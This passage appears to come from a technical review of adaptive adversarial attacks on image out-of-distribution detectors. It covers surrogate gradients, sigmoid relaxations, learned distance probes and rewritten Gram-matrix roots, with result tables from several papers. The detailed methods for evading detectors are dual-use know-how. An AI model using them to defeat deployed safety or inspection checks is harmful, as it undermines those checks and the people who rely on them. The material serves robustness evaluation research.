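A smooth relaxation replaces a step with a curve, usually a sigmoid, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) uses one in place of counting neighbours. The curve's steepness is hard to choose. For a value that lies 0.1 inside a limit and should count as 1, a sigmoid with steepness 100 gives 0.99995, but its slope there is only 0.0045. With steepness 1, the slope is a more useful 0.25, but the sigmoid gives only 0.52. The gradient nearly vanishes again if the curve is too steep, and the attacker may end up with images that don't fool the real detector if it is too gentle.

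The attacker can also train a small network to predict the output of an operation that lacks a usable gradient, then use the network's gradient. *AdvKnn* (2019) does this for neighbour search. The network is reliable only on inputs like those it was trained on, and the attack may produce images on which its predictions are wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports a related problem when attackers use a substitute for the whole classifier: even a copy with the same architecture can have very different internal features, and the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The attacker should therefore check every image against the real detector.

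The simplest replacement is to treat a quantity as constant in the backward pass. If a score is the ratio a/b, the attacker can recompute b at every step but differentiate only a. This works if changing a is enough to move the score past the threshold. It fails if a barely changes with the pixels, or if lowering a changes b in a way that cancels the gain.

Some functions have gradients that change abruptly over tiny distances. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Four hundred steps of ordinary PGD did not reliably make progress. The attack succeeded once it averaged the gradients from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of a normally trained network with this defence to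 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one to 0.16%. The defence's developers had reported 13.1% and 50.0%. Averaging doesn't help with a step function such as a neighbour count, because the average of many zero gradients is still zero.

When the score is a pure step function, the attacker can compare its values directly. The finite-differences method raises and lowers each pixel value slightly and records how the score changes. This takes 6,144 queries per step for a 32-by-32 colour image and 301,056 for a 224-by-224 one, so practical attacks use random directions instead. The change to the image must be large enough to alter the neighbour count but small enough that the result still reflects the score near the image. Other query attacks need only the detector's final decision, but they usually take many more queries.

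To test a detector for gradient masking, a query attack also has to query the detector's score. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. As a check for gradient masking, the paper reports a query attack, SimBA, with 1,000 queries per image. But SimBA queried the classifier's output instead of the detector's score, so the test could reveal masking only in the classifier.

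Some detectors lack a gradient only in certain regions. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), the networks trained on handwritten digits have flat outputs around most OOD images. The paper's attack partly overcame this by starting from points more likely to have a gradient, including the best images found against other networks. It also undid unsuccessful steps, because a step that was too long could easily land in another flat region.

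### A denominator held constant

*TriScore* tests this kind of replacement on a complete detector that combines energy with two other signals. None of these is a Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour or Gram-matrix score, so the results illustrate the technique but don't measure the robustness of detectors that use those scores.

One of the two other signals measures how much the predicted class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or cropped. The other, the boundary probe, estimates how easily the classifier's decision could change. It uses the margin Δ, which is the largest logit minus the average of the next four, and the gradient g of that margin with respect to the features at a late layer. Apart from tiny constants that prevent division by zero, the probe for one view of the image is

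B(x) = −log( Δ² / ‖g‖² ) = log ‖g‖² − 2 log |Δ|

If Δ is 6 and g has length 2, the features must move by about 3 to close the margin. A smaller distance gives a higher, more OOD-like score. The detector averages the probe over the original, mirrored and cropped views, and a gate gives more weight to whichever of the three signals is most unusual for the image.

The obstacle is the denominator, ‖g‖², because g is already a gradient and differentiating it with respect to the pixels takes second derivatives. The attack in *TriScore* therefore recomputes ‖g‖² in every forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. In the formula above, this removes the gradient of log ‖g‖² and leaves that of −2 log |Δ|. The attacker can still lower the score by widening the margin in favour of a wrong class, but no longer has a gradient for lowering it by shrinking g.

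On ResNet-50, the approximation should barely weaken the attack. Only averaging and the linear output layer come after the layer where the probe measures g, so g depends only on which classes have the five largest logits. Its exact derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere.

The attacker tried to make the classifier mislabel in-distribution images without the detector flagging them. Each step scaled two gradients to the same length, then combined the gradient of the classifier's error with λ times the gradient that lowers the detector's score. The attack ran for 40 steps with a budget of 4/255 on 2,000 images per network. The table gives the percentage of images that were misclassified and undetected, with the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of normal images. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, and the other two are convolutional networks.

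| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

Without adaptation (λ = 0), the attack succeeded on 16.3% to 77.0% of the images, depending on the network. With the best λ for each network, it succeeded on 86% to 99%. Swin-T had the lowest success rate under the unadapted attack but the highest under the adapted one.

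The choice of λ matters as much as the gradient. At λ = 4, the success rates are close to the 15 to 24% of images that the classifiers already mislabelled before the attack, apparently because the attack focused so heavily on the detector that it changed hardly any labels. Researchers who tried only λ = 2 or λ = 4 could have concluded that the detector withstands adaptive attacks.

The approximate gradient was good enough for the attack, but these results don't show how much it contributed. The attack used exact gradients for the other two signals, and no comparison run omitted the boundary probe or used its exact gradient. At least 99% of the same altered images also evaded several logit-based scores, including energy and maximum softmax probability, so the energy signal may have provided much of the useful gradient. The lower rate on ViT-B/16 is not evidence of robustness, since the attack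 used 40 steps without restarts.

The main benchmark in *TriScore* also includes an attack called "PGD-BPDA", but it targets only the classifier. An attack's name therefore doesn't show whether it dealt with a detector's missing gradients.

*TriScore* suggests that a random gate, or one with no usable gradient, could serve as a defence. A gate without a usable gradient would be deliberate gradient masking, and an attacker could substitute the gradient of the present gate, which is a smooth version of a rule that selects only the most unusual signal. The attacker would use the hard rule in the forward pass and the smooth gate in the backward pass.

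## How are nearest-neighbour detectors attacked?

Nearest-neighbour detectors use either distances or label counts. A distance detector, such as the one by Sun and colleagues, scores an image by its distance to the k-th closest training image, which an attacker can differentiate directly. Deep k-nearest neighbours instead counts the labels of the closest training images. This count is a step function, so the attacker has to use a surrogate gradient. Most published attacks are on label counts, although OOD benchmarks use the distance.

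### Moving towards the k-th neighbour

Because the image's feature vector u and all stored vectors have length 1, the squared distance to the k-th neighbour is

rₖ² = 2 − 2 u · u₍ₖ₎

and lowering it means narrowing the angle between the two vectors. A distance of 1 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a distance of 0.5 to about 29 degrees. At each step of PGD, the attacker looks up the current k-th neighbour, treats it as a fixed point and moves the image's features towards it.

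The k-th neighbour can change from one step of the attack to the next. Suppose k = 2, the stored vectors are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the image is at (0.1, 3), ignoring that real vectors have length 1. The left vector is the second-closest, so the first step moves the image down and to the left. Once the image has crossed the middle, the right vector is the second-closest, and the next step moves the image down and to the right. The downward movements add up, but the sideways ones cancel, so part of every step is wasted.

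An attacker can avoid searching for neighbours during the attack by choosing k stored vectors in advance and lowering the distances to all of them. With k = 50, the score is the distance to the 50th-closest stored vector, which can't exceed the largest of the 50 chosen distances. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the chosen vectors make up only 1% of one class. Lowering all 50 distances far enough is guaranteed to lower the score, but a small perturbation budget may not be enough to do so.

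Making the detector reject a normal image is harder. The attacker must move the image's features until at most 49 of the 50,000 stored vectors are within the threshold distance, and moving them away from one group of training images can bring them closer to another.

Little is known about how well such attacks work on this detector, because the nearest-neighbour scores tested by Borji, and by Lorenz and colleagues on ResNet-50, already did badly against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

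### Counting labels at every layer

The second design comes from Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, who wanted a classifier to accept a label only if the training data support it at every layer. For each layer, their method finds the 75 training images whose features are most similar to those of the new image. It then counts, for each possible label j, how many of these neighbours have a different label:

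α(x, j) = Σ over layers (number of neighbours whose label is not j)

The method judges whether a count is unusually high by comparing it with the counts for a calibration set, which in most of the experiments contains 750 held-out normal images with known labels. pⱼ is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as α(x, j). The method predicts the label with the largest pⱼ, and that value is the image's credibility.

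With four layers, for example, an image has 300 neighbours. If 270 of them are pictures of the digit 3, the count for that label is the remaining 30. If 120 of the 750 calibration images have a count of 30 or more, the label 3 gets a value of 0.16. When all 300 neighbours agree, the count is 0 and the credibility is 1.

A detector based on this method rejects images whose credibility falls below a threshold. Because credibility comes from a comparison with normal images, the threshold roughly sets the maximum share of normal images that the detector rejects, about 10% at a threshold of 0.1 and about half at 0.5.

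Credibility depends on whether the neighbours' labels agree, not on how close the neighbours are. An image far from all the training data still has 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, and if they all have the same label, its credibility is 1. In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, however, OOD images had low credibility on average. A digit classifier gave pictures of letters an average credibility of 6%, compared with an average softmax confidence of 33%. For a house-number classifier shown CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 15% and 52%. The two measures have different scales, so these gaps don't show which one better separates OOD images from in-distribution ones.

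### The robustness claimed for label counts

Papernot and McDaniel first tested attacks that target only the network's label. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the plain network and the neighbour method each classified correctly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and GTSRB contains traffic signs.

| Data | Attack | Budget (L-infinity) | Plain network | Deep k-nearest neighbours |
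|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | none | 0.7 | 94.4 |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | none | 4.7 | 80.5 |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| GTSRB | Carlini–Wagner | none | 3.0 | 74.5 |

The neighbour method recovers the correct label for most images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which changes an image as little as possible. At the early layers, the altered image still has neighbours from its true class, and these outnumber the wrong-class neighbours at the later layers. BIM alters images more, and the method still mislabels over 80% of them.

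The defence therefore depends on low credibility to detect BIM attacks. Most of the attacked traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 would also reject up to about half of the normal images.

Papernot and McDaniel also tested an attack designed for their method. It uses a guide image from another class and changes the attacked image until its first-layer features resemble the guide's. The attack changed the predicted label for 19.6% of the MNIST images at a budget of 0.3 and 70.0% of the SVHN images at 0.1. They still describe the method as robust to the adaptive attacks they considered, because the successful images looked ambiguous to people or showed the wrong digit.

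That is a fair point about the images they inspected, and both budgets are large (0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255). But it is weak evidence about better attacks. Their attack optimised only the first layer and relied on the later layers changing as a result. It also tried to copy one particular image, although fooling the method requires only that enough neighbours have the wrong label.

### A sigmoid in place of the vote

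Sitawarin and Wagner took up both points in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*. A training image counts as a neighbour if its distance d from the attacked image is below a threshold η, so its true vote is 1 below η and 0 above it. Their attack replaces this step with a smooth curve:

v(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(d − η)))

The number 4 sets the steepness. For a training image 0.5 beyond the threshold, the soft vote is 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, and its slope is about 4 · 0.12 · 0.88 ≈ 0.42 in size. The true vote and its slope are both 0. If the attacker brings the two images closer by 0.1, the soft vote rises to 0.17 while the true vote stays at 0. The gradient can therefore guide the attack long before the training image becomes a neighbour. At a distance of 2 beyond the threshold, the slope is only about 0.001, so training images that far away have little influence on the attack.

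The attack picks a wrong class and the 75 training images of that class whose first-layer features are closest to those of the attacked image. It then runs 400 steps of gradient descent to raise the sum of their soft votes over all layers. The threshold for each layer is the average distance from a training image to its 75th neighbour. Recomputing it for the attacked image at every step would be more accurate but much slower.

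Unlike backward pass differentiable approximation, this attack uses the smooth curve in both the forward and the backward pass. It checks the result against the real method only three times, near the end of the run. The mismatch did little harm on MNIST, the only dataset in the test:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Average L2 change | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83 | 0 | 0.66 |
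| First-layer matching, L-infinity 0.2 | 88.91 | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Sigmoid, L-infinity 0.2 | 17.44 | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| First-layer matching, L2 about 3.5 | 50.04 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid, L2 about 3.5 | 0.59 | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Sigmoid, L2 as small as possible | 0.00 | 2.16 | 0.05 |

For the attacks, the last two columns cover only the images that changed the label. First-layer matching is the adaptive attack of Papernot and McDaniel. At the same L-infinity budget, it left 88.91% of the images correctly classified, while the sigmoid attack left 17.44%. At a budget of 0.3, the sigmoid attack reduced accuracy to zero.

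In the last two rows, an average L2 change of 2.16 is enough to change every label, but the images have a credibility of only 0.05. Increasing the change to 3.38 raises the average credibility to 0.38. An attacker who needs to pass the credibility check must therefore keep altering the image after its label has changed, which is the opposite of what seemed to help against Mahalanobis distance.

A credibility threshold of 0.1 still accepted 28% of the adversarial images made at an L-infinity budget of 0.2 and 43% of those made at 0.3. It also lowered accuracy on normal images from 98.83% to 91.15%. If the 28% refers to images with a changed label, about 23% of all attacked images were both mislabelled and accepted at a budget of 0.2. Sitawarin and Wagner did not design the attack to raise credibility, so these rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. They note that credibility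 still detects adversarial images better than softmax confidence does.

*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) improves the attack so that it needs much smaller changes to the input, and tests it on deep k-nearest neighbours, a version that uses a single layer, and a related defence by Dubey and colleagues. None of the three appeared more robust than an ordinary network trained on adversarial images.

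### A small network that imitates the neighbours

*AdvKnn* replaces the search with a trained stand-in. Its designers attach a small block, a single fully connected layer, to one of the network's layers and train it to predict the labels of an image's neighbours. If 60 of the 75 neighbours are labelled 3 and 15 are labelled 8, the block should output 0.8 and 0.2 for these classes. The training loss is

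0.3 · (−log qₜ) + Σᵢ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ)

where p is the true distribution of neighbour labels, q is the block's prediction, and t is the label that wins the vote. The first term rewards predicting the winner, and the second rewards matching the whole distribution. A block trained only on the winner would largely learn to copy the original classifier. The distribution adds information about how close the vote is, which the attacker needs in order to know which changes would tip it.

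The attacker then runs FGSM or BIM on the block's output instead of the network's. The perturbation budgets are the same as in the original tests, 0.25 for MNIST and 0.05 for SVHN. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Data | No attack | FGSM on the network | FGSM on the block | BIM on the network | BIM on the block |
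|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.89 | 54.90 | 28.08 | 16.80 | 5.97 |
| SVHN | 90.35 | 28.60 | 19.94 | 17.90 | 10.23 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.28 | 31.65 | 24.65 | 16.28 | 12.88 |

With BIM, the attack on the block fools the method on 87% to 94% of the images. BIM already fools it on 82% to 84% when it attacks the unmodified network and ignores the neighbours, so the surrogate gradient adds only 3 to 11 points.

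The block matters more for credibility. *AdvKnn* reports an average credibility of 0.46 at an average L2 change of 3.0, compared with 0.10 at 3.5 for the sigmoid attack. But the 0.10 comes from the version with an L-infinity budget. The L2 version reached 0.38 at 3.4, so the advantage is smaller than the comparison suggests. In another test, a credibility threshold of 0.5 rejected 71.42% of the attacked images but also 47.54% of the normal ones, close to the half expected from the definition of credibility.

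### Comparing the classes' average similarities

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, dropped the vote altogether. For each class c, their attack finds the few training images closest to the original image at a given layer and computes the average cosine similarity s_c between them and the attacked image. It then treats these averages like logits. With y as the true class and τ as a temperature, the loss is

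L = −log( exp(s_y / τ) / Σ_c exp(s_c / τ) )

and the attacker raises it with PGD. This loss is smooth because the reference images stay the same throughout the attack.

Suppose there are two classes, with average similarities of 0.90 for the true class and 0.80 for the other, and the temperature τ is 0.03, the value that worked best at one of the layers. The true class then has a share of 0.97 and the loss is 0.035. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.85 for the true class and 0.86 for the other, the true class's share falls to 0.42 and the loss rises to 0.87. A small temperature makes the loss respond strongly to small differences in similarity, and these differences decide which class supplies the nearest neighbours.

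Wang and colleagues compared the three attacks on networks trained to resist adversarial images. They used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with a budget of 8/255 and five neighbours per layer. The table gives the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours when it looks for neighbours at the third block of layers, the fourth or both.

| Data and layers | ASK | Trained block | Sigmoid |
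|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, third | 35.1 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10, fourth | 36.7 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 41.0 | 54.1 | 54.9 |
| Imagenette, third | 34.4 | 58.8 | 51.4 |
| Imagenette, fourth | 26.7 | 44.9 | 56.5 |
| Imagenette, both | 34.5 | 50.5 | 58.4 |

Testing these classifiers with only the two older attacks would have overestimated their accuracy under attack by 13 to 24 points. The accuracy measured under ASK may also be too high, since a stronger attack could lower it further.

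The older attacks also made the neighbour method look much more robust than the network it was built on. Under PGD at the same budget, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network alone classified 31.65% of the images correctly. The neighbour method reached 50.8% to 60.7% under the sigmoid attack, but only 35.1% to 41.0% under ASK. A larger gap remains on Imagenette, where the plain network scored 19.6%. The two classifiers faced different attacks, so the remaining gaps are weak evidence that the neighbours help.

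Using more layers helped the defender only slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under ASK was 36.7% with the fourth block alone and 40.1% with all five blocks. Hiding the choice of layers didn't help much either. An attacker who targeted both the third and fourth blocks did at most 3.5 points worse than one who knew the defender searched only the third, and about as well as one who knew the defender searched only the fourth. Targeting a single wrong block weakened the attack more, leaving accuracy at 49.0% or 55.2%.

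The attack failed mostly on images surrounded by others of their own class. All 50 nearest neighbours belonged to the true class for 87% of the images on which the attack failed, compared with 23% of those on which it succeeded. This suggests that an attacker disguising an OOD image should aim for a compact group of training images, where small later disturbances are unlikely to undo the result.

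The main tests of ASK measure only accuracy. They show that the attack can change the predicted label, but they don't measure how many of its images would pass a credibility check.

### When the attacker has different reference images

All three attacks assume that the attacker has the defender's training images. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when the attacker lacks them. Its defence classifies every image, rejecting none, by averaging the network's predictions for the image's 50 nearest neighbours in a database of up to 50 billion web images.

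A defence using a database of one billion images raised ImageNet accuracy from 3.8% to 46.2% under a PGD attack that ignored the defence and changed each image by 6% of its L2 norm. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 68.1%.

Their strongest adaptive attack looks up the image's neighbours in the attacker's own database and pushes the image's features away from theirs. The defence offered only limited protection when the attacker and defender used the same database. When each had 500 million images, accuracy dropped rapidly as the overlap between their databases grew, but the defence stayed effective when the overlap was small.

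The attack was weak, so this result is not strong evidence for keeping the reference images secret. The attack took only 10 steps and never updated its list of neighbours. It also had no target class, so it pushed the image away from its original neighbours without regard to where it would end up. Under the improved attack from 2020, this kind of defence showed no advantage over adversarial training.

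Secrecy should also matter less for a distance detector. An attacker who disguises an OOD image has to move it into a neighbourhood of normal images, rather than out of a neighbourhood as in these tests. The attacker can find the crowded regions of feature space from any large sample of normal images, and the defender's stored vectors should be concentrated in the same regions. Borji's attack on Mahalanobis distance carried over to a detector fitted on other images for a similar reason. No experiment here tests this for the k-th neighbour distance.

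### Predicting the distance

The closest published attack on a distance detector comes from industrial inspection, the search for defective products. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025, revised 2026) attacks a detector that needs only one to eight pictures of flawless products. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network used without further training, divides each picture into 1,024 patches and computes 384 features for each. The detector stores the patches of the flawless pictures and scores each patch of a new picture by its cosine distance to the closest stored patch. The picture's score is the average of the highest 1% of these distances, or about ten patches.

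Khan and Krawczyk argue that the direct gradient of this score is "too noisy to drive standard gradient-based attacks", because small changes to the picture can switch the closest stored patch. They therefore train a three-layer network, the DistanceProbe, to predict log(1 + d) from a patch's features, where d is the patch's true distance to the closest stored patch. They train it on 50 further pictures of flawless products. On held-out patches, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was above 0.85 for every product.

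The attack runs 20 steps of PGD through the probe with a budget of 8/255. It raises the average predicted distance of normal patches and lowers that of defective ones. The table shows the AUROC for telling defective products from flawless ones without a defence. MVTec-AD, VisA and MPDD are product image datasets, and the column headings show the number of reference images.

| Data | 1 picture, before | After | 4 pictures, before | After | 8 pictures, before | After |
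|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 96.5 | 20.8 | 97.5 | 25.8 | 98.0 | 23.5 |
| VisA | 85.7 | 21.2 | 91.2 | 24.9 | 92.5 | 24.4 |
| MPDD | 74.8 | 30.1 | 78.7 | 32.1 | 81.9 | 34.1 |

After the attack, all the values are well below 50, so the detector usually rates flawless products as more anomalous than defective ones. Using more reference pictures improves detection when there is no attack, but adds at most 5 points under attack.

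The attack alters both groups of pictures, which lowers the AUROC more than altering one group would. But its objective partly conflicts with hiding a defect. In a picture of a defective product, it lowers the scores of the defective patches but raises those of the normal ones, and the detector averages the highest scores wherever they occur. This suits an attacker who wants the detector to mark the wrong spot. Lowering all the scores would be better for getting the product to pass, and would probably do more damage to the detector.

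### Is the direct gradient too noisy?

The experiments don't test the claim that the gradient of the true distances is too poor for an attack, which was the reason for using a probe. The main results don't include a comparison with PGD on the true distances, so the probe's success shows only that its own gradient is good enough.

The claim may not hold for an attacker who wants to lower the score. Suppose the two closest stored patches are at distances of 0.30 and 0.32, and the attacker moves the picture towards the first. If the second becomes the closest along the way, the score is lower than the distance to the first, so the switch helps the attacker. The attacker can also ignore any switches and keep moving towards the first patch.

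The argument is more plausible for raising the score. Moving away from the closest patch can bring another one closer, so the gradient may keep changing direction while the score hardly rises. Averaging the distances to several nearby patches should reduce this problem.

The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that a trained predictor is unnecessary. Their attack, which computes actual similarities to a fixed set of training images, did far better than the trained block of *AdvKnn*. Those tests concern classification, so the result may not hold for a distance score, but they show that a learned surrogate can be worse than a simple smooth function of the true distances.

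Using the probe changes the attack's objective as well as its gradient. The detector's score depends on about ten patches, while the attack averages over all patches, so every patch contributes to each step. This averaging could explain part of the probe's advantage over the direct gradient, if it has one. A useful experiment would run PGD for the same number of steps on the probe, on the true distances averaged over all patches, and on the detector's exact score, then measure all the altered pictures with the real detector.

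Khan and Krawczyk trained the probe only on patches of flawless products, so its predictions are least reliable for defects and for heavily altered patches, which are what the attack produces. The AUROCs after the attack are therefore upper limits on the detector's robustness.

The main result that carries over to OOD detection is that choosing the nearest neighbour does not protect a distance score from gradient attacks. Sun and colleagues' detector also measures the angle between normalised features, and an attacker could train a probe for it in the same way. The size of the effect may differ considerably. Their detector uses a network trained for the classes in question, compares one vector per image with 50,000 stored ones, and uses the 50th-closest. The inspection detector compares 1,024 patches with those of a few pictures and uses the single closest patch. Its pictures have about 600,000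 colour values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR image, and Fort's tests on enlarged images suggest that larger images are easier to attack.

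## How are Gram-matrix detectors attacked?

Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix detector measures which features occur together in an image and checks whether the results fall within the range seen in training. Its formula contains a root that can make ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) fail. Liang and colleagues rewrote the root and then made noise images whose scores matched those of real photographs. No published attack on the detector appears to have used small changes to photographs.

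### From channels to a score

A convolutional layer produces several channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. Writing each grid as a row gives a matrix F, with one row per channel and one column per position. The layer's Gram matrix is

G = F Fᵀ

The Gram matrix entry for channels i and j is the sum of the position-by-position products of their two rows. It is large when both patterns are strong in the same places.

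Sastry and Oore also compute higher-order versions,

G⁽ᵖ⁾ = ( Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ )^(1/p)

for every order p from 1 to 10. The power and the root apply to each number separately. Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions, with the values (1, 2, 0) in channel 1 and (0, 1, 3) in channel 2. The entries are:

| Entry | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 with itself | 5 | 4.12 | 4.00 |
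| Channel 1 with channel 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Channel 2 with itself | 10 | 9.06 | 9.00 |

As the order rises, each entry in the Gram matrix approaches the largest single product. Sastry and Oore included higher orders because some OOD images had many tiny activations that added up to ordinary-looking correlations.

The detector stores the smallest and largest value of every entry for each class, taken over the training images that the network assigns to that class. For a new image, it looks up the ranges for the predicted class and computes the deviation of each entry v:

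- 0 if v lies between the minimum and the maximum
- (min − v) / |min| if v is below the minimum
- (v − max) / |max| if v is above the maximum

If the three ranges at order 1 are 3 to 6, 4 to 8 and 2 to 8, the values 5, 2 and 10 have deviations of 0, 0.5 and 0.25. Their sum is 0.75, to which the full detector adds the deviations for the other nine orders. This gives the layer's deviation δₗ(x), and the final score is

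Δ(x) = Σₗ δₗ(x) / E[δₗ]

where E[δₗ] is the layer's average deviation over held-out normal images. If that average were 0.25, the layer in the example would contribute 3 to the score.

This division makes each layer contribute 1 on average for the held-out images, so their average score equals the number of layers. Normal images therefore have deviations too, so an attacker doesn't need to bring every correlation into range.

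A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries at each order. To save time, Sastry and Oore replaced them with the 512 row sums in their main experiments, which changed the results by less than half a point. In the example, the row sums at order 1 are 7 and 12. Using row sums probably helps an attacker, because an entry that is too large can offset one that is too small in the same row.

### Detection without OOD examples

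The Gram-matrix detector was attractive because it needs no OOD images for tuning, whereas the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector uses them to fit its layer weights. The Gram-matrix detector's ranges come from the training images, and its layer averages come from held-out normal images.

Sastry and Oore tested it on 24 combinations of network, training data and OOD data. It caught the most OOD images in 15 of them, roughly tied for first in six and came second in three. The comparison favoured the Mahalanobis detector, which they tuned on a sample of the same OOD data used in the test. The AUROCs for the 34-layer networks include:

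| Training data | OOD data | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 91.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 77.2 | 98.2 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 67.9 |

The detector does badly on near-OOD data, which the 24 combinations left out. With CIFAR-10 as training data, it caught only 32.9% of CIFAR-100 images at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who submits an unmodified CIFAR-100 image therefore has about a two-in-three chance of passing the detector.

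Correlations between different channels added little. Averaged over the other datasets, the detector caught 95.4% of OOD images using only each channel's product with itself, 95.6% using only pairs of different channels, and 95.7% using both. Correlations from early layers separated the images better than those from late layers.

### Where the gradient fails

The score jumps whenever the predicted class changes, and moving an image's Gram-matrix values into the ranges for "cat" helps only if the classifier also labels the image a cat. The attacker can therefore choose a class at the start and add the classifier's error on that class to the objective.

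The zero gradient inside each range is an obstacle only for an attacker who wants a normal image rejected. That attacker can start with the correlations that are already out of range, or replace the deviation with

(v − mean)² / variance

which has a gradient inside the range too. Sastry and Oore tried this formula as an alternative detector. It caught only 80.2% of SVHN images on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 97.6% for the ranges, but a surrogate only has to point the attack in a useful direction.

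The root causes more trouble. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the products of two channels at each position, their entry at order p is

s = ( Σᵢ qᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

Unmodified PGD can fail against a Gram-matrix detector because the gradient is sometimes undefined, and a researcher could mistake this failure for robustness. Backpropagation multiplies the slope of the root by the slope of the power. If two channels are never active at the same position, every product of their activations is zero, so for orders above 1 the root has an infinite slope and the power has a slope of zero. Multiplying infinity by zero gives "not a number". Since the score adds up all the entries, one undefined value can spoil the gradient for the whole image.

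The function itself is not steep. For non-negative products that are not all zero, the combined slope with respect to qᵢ is

(qᵢ / s)^(p−1)

which always lies between 0 and 1. The infinite slope appears only because the software differentiates the root and the power separately.

High orders could still slow an attack. In the example, channel 2 multiplied by itself gives the products 0, 1 and 9, whose slopes at order 5 are 0, about 0.00015 and almost exactly 1. The gradient therefore acts almost entirely on the strongest position. Once the attack has weakened that position, another may become the strongest, and the attack must then weaken that one.

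### Rewriting the root

Liang and colleagues ran into infinite and undefined gradients when they first attacked the detector. They replaced the root of each sum B with

exp( (1/p) · log(B + 10⁻⁴⁰) )

At order 5, a sum of zero now gives 10⁻⁸ instead of 0. The slope there is about 2 × 10³¹, which is finite, so multiplying it by zero gives zero.

They also switched from single to double precision, which stores numbers with more digits and over a much wider range. The new formula needs the wider range because 10⁻⁴⁰ is below the smallest number that single precision can store at full accuracy, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸.

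Liang and colleagues made the images with the rewritten formula and scored them with the original one, so their results apply to the detector's actual root. The attack used the rewritten formula in both the forward and backward passes, whereas backward pass differentiable approximation uses a substitute only in the backward pass. This should have little effect here, since the two formulas differ by at most 10⁻⁸ at the orders tested.

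For orders above 5, the gradients were still infinite or undefined. Liang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the rewritten root is unlikely to be the only one, because at order 10 its slope at zero is about 10³⁵, far below the double-precision limit of about 10³⁰⁸. An attacker could try dividing all the products by the largest one before taking powers, then multiplying the result by it after taking the root. This gives the same value without extremely small or large numbers in the intermediate steps. If the remaining errors come from the powers and roots, using higher orders doesn't give the detector lasting protection.

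### Noise with the score of a photograph

The attack started from random noise and minimised

( Δ(x) − Δ(x′) )²

where x is the noise image and x′ is a real test image. It ran for 100 steps with an L2 budget of 10, on ResNets that Sastry and Oore had made available. Liang and colleagues used only the first 500 test images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, because the detector is slow and they had to process images one at a time.

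The AUROC was 50.0 on both datasets, and the altered images still looked like noise. Each noise image scored nearly the same as its paired real image, so the small sample is not a serious weakness. In Sastry and Oore's own tests, the detector had caught 100% of two kinds of random noise, so the attack probably started from images that were very easy to detect.

Liang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can manipulate the score arbitrarily, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They limited both the attack and the detector to orders 1 to 5, and did not test the attack on the full detector, which uses ten orders. They justify this limit by noting that, with orders up to 5, the method already beats the Mahalanobis detector. However, the figure they cite shows detectors that each use a single order, and detection generally improved with higher orders before levelling off.

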